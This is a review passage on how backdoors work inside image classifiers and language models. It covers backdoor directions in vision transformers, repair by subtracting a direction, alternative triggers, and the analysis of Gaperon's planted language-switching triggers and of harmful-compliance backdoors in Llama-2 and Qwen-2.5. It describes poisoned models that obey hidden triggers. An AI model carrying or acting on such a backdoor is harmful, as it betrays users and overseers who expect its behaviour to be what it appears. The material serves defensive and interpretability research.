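*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tries all three interventions. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and represents each square by a vector called a token. Its 12 blocks, applied one after another, update the tokens and pass information between them. An extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole image, and the read-out uses only the class token.

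The main results cover 33 downloaded networks in which the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. Other researchers had trained them on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Karayalçin and colleagues calculated the direction twice, once from the class token alone and once from all tokens. To remove a direction, they changed the weights so that no block's output had any component along it. The table gives average percentages.

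| Measure | No intervention | Class-token direction | All-token direction | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images assigned to the target after adding r | – | 67.6 | 93.7 | – |
| Triggered images assigned to the target | 97.7 | – | – | 6.7 |
| Triggered images assigned to their true class | 2.1 | 21.3 | 53.8 | 64.7 |
| Clean accuracy | 82.8 | – | – | 82.0 |

Adding the all-token direction worked almost as well as the trigger, but subtracting it repaired only about half of the triggered images. Removing the direction nearly eliminated the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The exception was Blended, the faint overlay, on CIFAR-100. At 5% poisoning, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%.

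Overall clean accuracy hides a larger cost, however. For individual networks, Karayalçin and colleagues also report recall, the share of a class's genuine images that the network classifies correctly. They don't name the class, but it must be a single one, because one network has a recall of zero and a clean accuracy of 81.6%. It is presumably the target class. These are the CIFAR-100 networks at 5% poisoning, including some with attack success below 90%:

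| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 78.7 | 0.0 | 91 | 70 |
| Blended (overlay) | 99.5 | 53.9 | 92 | 81 |
| SSBA (faint pattern that varies by image) | 98.0 | 0.1 | 89 | 74 |
| BPP (fewer colour levels) | 98.2 | 0.0 | 73 | 38 |
| WaNet (warping) | 75.8 | 0.0 | 75 | 14 |
| TrojanNN (patch) | 99.7 | 0.0 | 90 | 0 |

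With 100 classes, losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by less than a point. If the recall figures refer to the target class, the TrojanNN network had stopped recognising that class at all, so its attack success rate of zero is not evidence that removal isolated the backdoor. The WaNet result is only slightly better.

Removal worked more convincingly against BadNets. Afterward, the network assigned 80.7% of triggered images to their true class, close to its clean accuracy of 81.8%, and kept most of its recall. On Tiny-ImageNet, removal even worked against TrojanNN at 10% poisoning, cutting attack success from 99.8% to 0.8% while recall fell only from 92% to 88%.

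The drops in recall suggest that the backdoor direction partly overlapped with features the networks used to recognise the target class. If the trigger used a direction of its own, as in the network that represents a triggered dog as (1, 0, 1), removing that direction would not affect genuine cats. The amount of overlap apparently varied with the attack and the dataset.

### How the direction moves through the layers

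Karayalçin and colleagues also added and subtracted the direction at each layer in turn. For patches and fixed overlays, the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers. The class-token direction had almost no effect there, then became effective within two or three layers.

The all-token direction's success in the first layers is weak evidence that the model has learned a trigger feature. Those layers have done little processing, so adding the average effect of a fixed patch to every token there is much like pasting the patch onto the picture.

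The class token is more informative because it is identical for every image before the first block, so it starts with no trace of the trigger. The sudden rise shows roughly where information about the trigger reaches the part of the network that the read-out uses. For SSBA, this happened around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets.

Subtle triggers such as SSBA, WaNet and BPP reached the class token earlier than patches and overlays. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect a subtle trigger's small disturbances in each token separately, whereas a fixed pattern looks different in each square and so requires different detectors in different places. They found similar results when they tested BadNets and WaNet on two other transformer designs.

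They also looked for this early processing in the weights by measuring, for each class, how strongly the outputs of the early layers aligned with the class's read-out weights. The target class stood out clearly in networks with WaNet and BPP backdoors, was often borderline with SSBA, and did not stand out with TrojanNN. With WaNet and BPP, early layers therefore seem to contribute directly to the target class's score, without much further processing.

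### Comparison with adversarial examples

Karayalçin and colleagues also tested whether adversarial perturbations use the backdoor direction. They changed clean images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 to push the network away from the correct answer, without targeting a particular class. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the class token and the backdoor direction.

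On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, 41% of the perturbed images ended up in the target class under BPP, 8% under BadNets, 4% under WaNet and 0.2% under Blended. At the seventh layer, the average similarities were:

| Attack | Images that reached the target class | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| WaNet | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| BadNets | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Perturbations that reached the target class under BPP and WaNet therefore had much the same internal effect as the trigger. Under BadNets their effect was different. Their similarity rose to only 0.29 by the eleventh layer, and any image that the network is about to assign to the target class might be that similar. The attacks probably differ because a small perturbation can reproduce the subtle disturbances used by BPP and WaNet but not the bright patch used by BadNets.

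The results also depend on the dataset. Under SSBA at the same poisoning rate, 2,224 of 3,200 perturbed images were classified as the target class on Tiny-ImageNet, but only 2 of 3,200 on CIFAR-100.

Perturbing triggered images returned 20% to 50% of them to their true class. In the later layers, the perturbations pointed strongly against the backdoor direction, often with a similarity below −0.5, even for images that ended up in another wrong class. This fits the idea that a perturbation has to undo the trigger's effect before the predicted class can change. But an image can't leave the target class unless that class's score falls, so almost any mechanism would produce some opposition to the backdoor direction in the last layers.

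### Whether the original content survives

If subtracting a direction restores an image's true class, the network must have retained some information about the original content. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested this subtraction in convolutional networks with seven attacks, all at 10% poisoning. They calculated the direction, r, from 100 pairs of clean and triggered images and subtracted it at one of five depths. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network then classified correctly.

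| Attack | Clean accuracy | No repair | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended | 93.6 | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| FTrojan (frequency pattern) | 93.6 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
| BPP | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
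| Input-aware (varies by image) | 91.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

In 10 of the 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, the best depth brought accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The largest gap was 13.4 points. These are best-case figures because Ahlers and colleagues compared all five depths and reported the best.

The high figures in the first-convolution column are weak evidence about learned features. A convolution only computes weighted sums, so subtracting r right after it has the same effect as subtracting the trigger's average pixel change from the image. This subtraction turns a BadNets patch into a square of average colour and nearly cancels a fixed-pattern trigger.

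A single direction in pixel space fails to repair WaNet images because warping changes different pixels in different pictures, so the average change is almost blank. By the second block, one direction repairs nearly 90% of the warped images. The network has converted varied pixel changes into a consistent internal change, which is good evidence that it computes a trigger feature. For the input-aware trigger, the change becomes consistent only in the last block.

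The last column is the most useful for judging whether content survives. If the trigger moved every picture to the same point in the last block, subtracting r would move them all to another single point. The network would then give them all the same answer, and about 10% would be correct. The actual figures range from 39% to 88%, so the content is not completely lost.

The trigger may still have weakened the content. If triggered dogs and horses lie only a third as far apart as clean ones, subtracting r moves them back around the right centre without changing the distance between them, and the read-out may still tell them apart. Successful repair is therefore compatible with Granziol's finding that the trigger drew the class averages much closer together.

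Lower accuracy in the later blocks could mean that the network has discarded content, or that the trigger's effect by then varies too much between images for one average to fit. Training a new classifier to predict the true class from the triggered representations would help distinguish these explanations, because the classifier would not depend on a single direction.

Ahlers and colleagues found that repair often works best in earlier layers than those where Jebreel and colleagues could most easily separate triggered from genuine images. Detection requires a large gap between triggered images and the target class, while repair requires a consistent shift and intact content.

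All these directions came from pairs of images with a known trigger. Ahlers and colleagues also tested a version for defenders who don't know the trigger but have a separate detector that flags suspicious inputs. This version averages two estimates of r. The first is the mean representation of the flagged images minus that of clean images. The second is the mean representation of the flagged images minus their mean representation after blurring and colour changes, which the researchers expect to damage the trigger more than the content.

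After ten flagged inputs, this version classified 64% to 86% of triggered images correctly in the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, compared with 76% to 94% when the trigger was known and the best depth was used. On traffic signs, it classified 42% to 87% correctly after ten inputs. A useful direction can therefore be found without knowing the trigger, but the test assumed that every flagged input was poisoned.

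### Different patterns with the same effect

If the network responds to an internal direction, patterns other than the original trigger may also activate it. Abad and colleagues call these patterns alternative triggers. They first tested the direction d in an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, in the layer just before the read-out. They moved the representations of 100 clean images along d by increasing fractions of the distance that the trigger would have moved them. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

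This confirms that adding d can produce the target answer. But because d is added so close to the read-out, the result adds little to the paper's other finding, that d raises the target class's score when multiplied by the read-out weights. As more of d is added, the score rises steadily, and the softmax turns this into the S-shaped rise in probability. Comparing d with other directions of the same length would show how unusual it is.

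Abad and colleagues argue informally that alternative triggers must exist. They call this a proof, but the March 2026 version of their paper contains no formal theorem. They define a trigger as a small change to an image that produces the target label with high probability, and they assume that small random disturbances usually don't change the label of either a triggered or a clean image. This already implies that slightly noisy copies of the trigger work, but not that very different patterns do.

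For those, they turn to the read-out. If the trigger changes an image's representation by d_x, the target class's score changes by

w_t · d_x = (w_t · d)(d · d_x) + u · d_x,

where w_t is the target class's list of weights and u is the part of it at right angles to d. They expect the last term to be small. On average it is exactly zero, because the average of d_x points along d by definition. Any image change that moves the representation far enough along d should therefore raise the target score, whatever it looks like.

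The argument doesn't prove that a small change to the image can do what it requires of an alternative trigger. Abad and colleagues consider this likely because a network maps many different images to similar representations, but the evidence for it has to come from their experiments.

They searched for a separate perturbation for each image that would raise the target probability and move the representation along d. With changes of up to 32 brightness levels, this succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network. But a standard targeted search that ignored d succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, the standard search did slightly better than the search along d for all four attacks.

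Clean networks are also vulnerable to targeted perturbations, so they are the important comparison. Abad and colleagues report that the original triggers fail on clean networks, but they don't report how often a targeted search succeeds on them. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the search's success on backdoored networks depends on the backdoor. Alignment with d can't tell us either, because the search explicitly rewards it.

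The same problem affects Abad and colleagues' results on defences. Two methods for repairing poisoned networks reduced the original triggers' success on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%, but new perturbations still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. They conclude that the defences left the backdoor direction in place, but the repaired networks may just have been vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, as ordinary networks are.

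### An earlier test with clean networks as controls

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, had already found alternative triggers and included the missing control. Their triggers were fixed patches that worked on many images, so they fit the usual meaning of a trigger better than perturbations calculated for each image. To find candidates, they computed large adversarial perturbations for a noise-resistant version of the network, and a person picked out suspicious coloured regions.

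In a five-class ImageNet network with a BadNets backdoor, the best of these patches succeeded 89.2% of the time and the original trigger 72.6%, although the patches looked very different from the trigger. Random crops from the same perturbed images succeeded only 11% of the time. The comparison with the trigger somewhat favours the new patches, since Sun and colleagues report the best of several and tested them on only 200 images.

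In a small user study, five participants used the method on a benchmark of poisoned and clean networks. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on the poisoned networks and 6% on the clean ones, so poisoning must have created most of the vulnerability to these patches.

The way Sun and colleagues trained their BadNets networks suggests an explanation. They retrained only the last layer of a network that had already learned its features from ordinary photographs. Poisoning could therefore only change how the last layer used existing features, not create a new trigger detector. If the last layer came to treat some of those features, perhaps patches of strong colour, as evidence for the target class, any other patch with the same features would also trigger the backdoor.

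In a fully trained network, the trigger feature might be more specific, and alternative triggers might be harder to find. Sun and colleagues also didn't measure representations, so their results do not show whether the new patches move images along the same direction as the original trigger. Measuring this in both poisoned and clean networks would test Abad and colleagues' claim more directly.

### Orthogonality and linearity

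The methods above work best if the trigger has a consistent effect that is separate from ordinary content. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, a 2024 study of 14 attacks and 12 defences, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues divide this condition into two properties, orthogonality and linearity.

Orthogonality concerns the weights. Suppose a network first learns the backdoor, reaching weights θ_b, and then learns the ordinary task, reaching θ_c. If the weights change little enough for a linear approximation to hold, the output for a triggered image x after the second stage is

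f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + g(x) · (θ_c − θ_b),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ_b. If the second stage changes the weights only at right angles to g(x), the last term is zero and the backdoor survives unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also prove a weaker result for ordinary training, in which the possible damage to the backdoor grows with the overlap between the gradients of triggered and clean images.

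In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 epochs, then on clean data alone for 100. Accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%, as expected from the counting argument. The angle between the gradients was 71° after the first stage and 73° after the second. They treat about 70° as orthogonal in practice, so their exact theorem applies only approximately.

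For the read-out, the gradient of a class's score with respect to that class's weights is the representation. In the three-activation example, a clean dog is (1, 0, 0) and a triggered dog is (1, 0, 1), so the angle between their gradients is 45°. If the trigger activation is 4 instead of 1, the angle rises to 76°. A trigger feature that dominates the representation therefore brings the gradients closer to orthogonal, even though the dog content is unchanged. In earlier layers, the relation between gradients and representations is more complicated.

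Linearity means that a flat boundary, or hyperplane, separates triggered inputs from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because triggers produce very large values inside the network, and ReLU neurons behave linearly when their inputs are large and positive.

Even when a flat boundary separates triggered from clean images, subtracting the average change caused by the trigger may not repair the triggered ones. Suppose clean dogs lie at (1, 0) and clean horses at (−1, 0), and the trigger moves dogs to (−1, 3) and horses to (1, 3). A horizontal line at height 1.5 separates triggered from clean images perfectly. The average change is (0, 3), and subtracting it puts the triggered dogs where the clean horses were. Repair requires the trigger to change different images in similar ways, which is a stronger condition than linear separability.

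### Attacks that a single direction may not describe

Zhang and colleagues identify source-specific backdoors as one of two kinds of attack with low orthogonality and low linearity. They think these backdoors use features of the source class as part of the trigger, so the weights involved in the backdoor overlap with those that classify ordinary images. They report that making patch attacks source-specific lowers their orthogonality and makes them more resistant to a defence that retrains the network with guidance from a clean one.

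An average direction could badly misrepresent such a backdoor. If the trigger moves dogs 9 units towards "cat" and leaves the other eight non-target classes unmoved, the average over all nine classes is only 1 unit. Adding this average to a dog probably wouldn't make the model classify it as a cat, and subtracting it from a dog with the trigger would leave most of the trigger's effect in place. An average over dogs alone would have the right length, but adding it to a horse might make the model classify the horse as a cat, which the real trigger doesn't do.

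The other kind is the composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features, such as objects from two particular classes in the same picture. Such an attack may have no separate trigger feature to remove. The direction from pictures of one object to pictures of both would consist largely of the second object's features, so removing it would also damage the network's ability to recognise that object on its own.

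None of the three 2026 studies tested source-specific or composite attacks. Most of their attacks used one method of adding the trigger to send every class to the same target, which is the setting where a single direction is most likely to work. Even in that setting, the Blended attack on CIFAR-100 largely survived removal in the vision transformers, and the best depth for repair ranged from the first convolution to the last block.

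## Backdoor features in language models

In an image classifier, the target class has its own list of read-out weights, so a trigger can produce the attacker's answer by raising one score. A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, adds one of them to the text and repeats. The attacker may want a whole behaviour, such as continuing an English text in French, which no single score represents. The right French word depends on what the text is about, so a trigger that only raised the scores of common French words would produce gibberish.

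Poisoning might build a separate route from the trigger to French output, or it might connect the trigger to features that the model already uses to continue French text. The second possibility is the closest analogue of a trigger that counts as a feature of the target class.

Language models are transformers, like the vision models in the previous section, but their tokens are pieces of text. Each layer adds its output to the tokens' vectors, which together make up the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position.

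Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter for a backdoor. They run the model with and without the trigger, copy one activation from the triggered run into the other, and measure how far the output moves towards the triggered output.

### Heads that serve both the trigger and the language

The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters (1B, 8B and 24B) in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*.

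They cut 1,000 English passages after 20 to 100 words, translated the pieces, and ranked the attention heads in two ways:

- **Trigger heads:** The model read an English text followed by a fake trigger, a Latin phrase with as many tokens as the real one. The researchers replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They then measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of the French continuation.
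- **Language heads:** The model read an English text without any trigger. The researchers replaced one head's output with its average output on French text and took the same measurement.

They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each ranking and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = shared / (20 − shared).

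In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). Across all three sizes, it ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average. That baseline is easy to beat because both kinds of head tend to lie in later layers, but even random lists drawn only from the last third of the network would share only about 0.3 heads on average.

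Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, served as another control. The models used many of the same heads for them as for French and German, which suggests that these heads ordinarily help the models represent the output language. A Gaperon model trained without triggers would be a stricter control.

The same head can produce different features for two inputs, because its output depends on the input. Lasnier and colleagues therefore compared the average output of each model's most strongly shared head after the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Similarities between French and German were closer to zero. This is direct evidence that the representations overlap, but it covers only one head per model, and the similarity for French in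 the 8B model was only 0.37.

The method also favours heads near the output. Both rankings score heads by their effect on the same French token, so a late head that helps choose French words can rank highly in both, however the trigger's signal reached it.

Removing the shared heads gave mixed results. Lasnier and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For German, removing the shared heads raised perplexity by about 0.2 to 50 more than removing random heads did, depending on the model, both with and without the trigger. For French, it made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. They suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. The shared heads can therefore help the trigger produce French without being necessary for it. Perplexity may also understate the effect, because the model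 can infer the language from the first few French words.

### Early detection and late output

Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger gathers at its last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 8B model, it had gathered there by 12.5% of the depth, or about layer 4 of 32. But the three heads with the clearest French overlap were in layers 27 and 30, so the signal has to cross most of the network to reach them.

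*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger's signal through the 8B model using a probe, a simple classifier, trained at each layer to distinguish French text from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. After the trigger, however, their classification was mostly English in the middle and late layers and returned firmly to French only at the last layer.

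The signal was still present in between. The researchers replaced the vector at the trigger's last token with one from a run in which common English words stood in for the trigger. This removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at each of the three depths they tested. The replacement can also damage the text, because ordinary information passes through the same position.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal exists. They trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, and the average difference between French and English was too inconsistent in layers 16 to 29 to define a reliable direction. A probe can also miss a signal that points partly towards French if the English text before it pushes more strongly the other way.

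The last MLP converted the signal into French. Patching that MLP alone restored 62% of the trigger's effect on the difference between French and English scores, about three times as much as any other component. The researchers conclude that the MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. But they used ordinary French only as a reference for the probes and did not patch it, so the claim about ordinary French needs a direct test.

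The two studies are consistent if the trigger has its own signal for most of the network and activates the ordinary language features near the end. In the earlier three-activation example, a triggered dog image would keep a separate activation for the square until late layers turned on the cat features. Jebreel and colleagues found that triggered images similarly approach the target class in the late layers of image classifiers.

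The model also responds to variations of the phrase its developers planted. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original word order and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders. Complete reversal reduced success to 69.8%. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries mostly destroyed the effect. These results suggest that early layers detect each word separately and then add the results together, which would make word order less important.

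In an earlier study, *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3-8B, a language model from Meta, to call negative film reviews positive when a certain word followed them. They used a tuned lens, which translates each layer's vector into a prediction of the next token. The predicted label emerged well before the end of the network for clean reviews, but only in the last few layers for triggered ones.

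Their numerical measure supports this less clearly than the plots do. For each of the last ten layers, it multiplies the layer number by the probability of the most likely token, and averages the results. A label with a probability of 90% throughout layers 23 to 32 scores 24.8, and one that reaches 90% only in the last two layers scores 5.7. But a label with a steady 45% scores 12.4, so a low score can mean a later answer or a less certain model. The difference between 100 clean and 100 triggered reviews was highly significant, but it could reflect both. A late answer also doesn't imply late detection, since Gaperon detects its trigger in the early layers.

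### Features that detect and features that control

If the trigger has its own signal, researchers should be able to isolate that signal. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate it in the 1B and 8B Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders, which were also used in the Gemma study described earlier. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector from a few feature directions in a large dictionary.

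The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but inactive in translation requests and ordinary training text. They gave each feature an F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate it with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

They then used 100 prompts to test whether the features control the backdoor. They set selected features to zero on triggered prompts, and they added individual features' directions to prompts without the trigger. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, from autoencoders trained on data with extra triggered examples. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

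| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Prompts switched without the trigger | Fall in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

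Every source contained features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only residual-stream features gave substantial control. This is partly because the attention and MLP outputs contain only what layer 15 adds, while the residual stream also contains what earlier layers wrote. The trigger's signal forms well before layer 15, so removing a copy from that layer's attention output leaves the original in the residual stream.

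Perfect detection was also easy to achieve, because all the triggered examples for one language ended with the same phrase. A feature that only responded to the phrase's last word in context could score 1 without having any part in the backdoor. Fake Latin triggers, which Lasnier and colleagues used, would have made the test harder.

Even within the residual stream, F1 scores did not predict control over the model's output. Two autoencoders at layer 15 had French detectors with F1 scores of 0.999 and 0.998. The best feature tested from the first made the model switch to French on 89% of untriggered prompts, while the best from the second did so on only 4%.

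In the first autoencoder, the best detector of the French trigger was also the best detector of the German one. Unless it activates more strongly for one trigger than the other, it can indicate that a trigger is present but not which language should follow. In a separate set of autoencoders, one per layer, the two triggers shared a best detector in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the 8B model, and in none of the 10 in the 1B model.

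Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because it makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data. However, they also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, and at layer 15 of the 8B model these contained one feature that induced German on 93% of prompts and another that induced French on 91%. This complicates their explanation, because the model can evidently be pushed into German at that layer, though not with the trigger-related features they tried.

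Even before the researchers removed any features, reconstructing the activations with these trigger-free autoencoders cut switching on triggered prompts to 16% for French and zero for German. This would be expected if the trigger's signal were separate from the ordinary language features in the middle of the network, but a sparse reconstruction can also lose other necessary information.

By the last layer, the features mainly followed the output language. The best French detector there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on those prompts. Removing the selected features did not reduce switching, which rose from 71% to 77%.

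### Removing heads and adding a vector

Control experiments on other backdoors also gave uneven results. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, on 1,000 examples with a 10% poisoning rate. They studied three backdoors. One changed a news category, another produced a fixed refusal, and the third made the model comply with harmful requests.

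The researchers inserted each head's average output on triggered inputs into a clean run and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the attacker's output. They removed the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total. In a separate test, they summed those heads' average outputs to make a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from a layer's representation on triggered inputs or added to it on clean ones. The table gives attack success in percent, using the best layer for each vector intervention.

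| Model | Backdoor | With the trigger | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | News category | 100 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | News category | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
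| Qwen-2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

The paper's headline result, that removing about 3% of heads cuts attack success by over 90%, holds for only two of the six combinations, both in Llama-2. The vector was more effective, but it too worked poorly on harmful compliance in Qwen-2.5. Subtracting vectors built from randomly chosen heads lowered success by only 2 to 10 points, and adding them raised it to at most 6.7%. The effect therefore depends on which heads go into the vector, although vectors from random heads may also be shorter.

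A damaged model would stop giving the attacker's news category or exact refusal, so lower success on those backdoors in Yu and colleagues' tests could partly reflect general damage. For harmful compliance, they counted any response without certain refusal phrases as a success, which would include gibberish. The fall to 3.5% in Llama-2 is therefore good evidence, because it means the model was refusing again. The rise to 85.2% after adding the vector is weaker evidence that the vector restored the intended behaviour, because gibberish would also count as success.

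Unlike the backdoor directions in image models, the vector is computed without subtracting the heads' outputs on clean inputs, so it can include ordinary content as well as the trigger's effect.

These experiments also don't test whether the backdoor reuses existing features. Llama-2 already refuses many harmful requests, so researchers could test this directly by comparing the heads behind its ordinary refusals with those behind the planted refusal. Backdoors also may not depend on a few important heads in every model. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) found that no single head accounted for the effect in language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words.

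### From language switching to harmful behaviour

The evidence for reuse comes mainly from one research group, one model family and two triggers. The evidence for the full path from trigger to output comes from the French trigger in a single model, because the same analysis of the German trigger gave results too noisy to interpret. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another model family with a planted language trigger, but the trigger did not work reliably in their early tests.

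A backdoor that switches the output language is also likely to reuse the model's existing features. The model learns to write French mostly from ordinary text, and the poisoned examples only teach it when to do so, so a second French-writing system for the trigger would be redundant. The same should hold for any backdoor whose output requires a skill the model already has, such as writing code. We can therefore expect triggered and ordinary text to share features near the model's output, but we can't infer where the trigger's signal will join them.

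Producing a fixed sentence takes less skill, so a model could memorise it and connect it to the trigger more directly. In both models that Yu and colleagues tested, the fixed-refusal backdoor best survived the removal of attention heads. This is consistent with a more separate route from the trigger to the refusal, but the backdoor could also have survived because many other heads or the MLPs supported it.

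Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so a trigger for harmful compliance might activate features for the harmful behaviour, suppress features for refusal, or do both. In the Gemma study, the trigger suppressed some ordinary features, so it could plausibly suppress refusal features too. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need dedicated ones.

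Antoun and colleagues describe some features as detecting the trigger, others as carrying its effect forward, and others as reflecting the resulting behaviour. They expect this division of roles to generalise better than the particular layers or features. Part of their account must be true of any working backdoor, since the model has to detect the trigger and the trigger has to affect the output. Experiments have to establish whether separate features perform these roles, and the Gaperon experiments do so only for language switching.

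A better test of generalisation would repeat the head-overlap experiment on a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It would compare the heads that respond to the trigger with those active when the model complies for some other reason. The controls would be fake triggers and a model trained on the same data without the backdoor.
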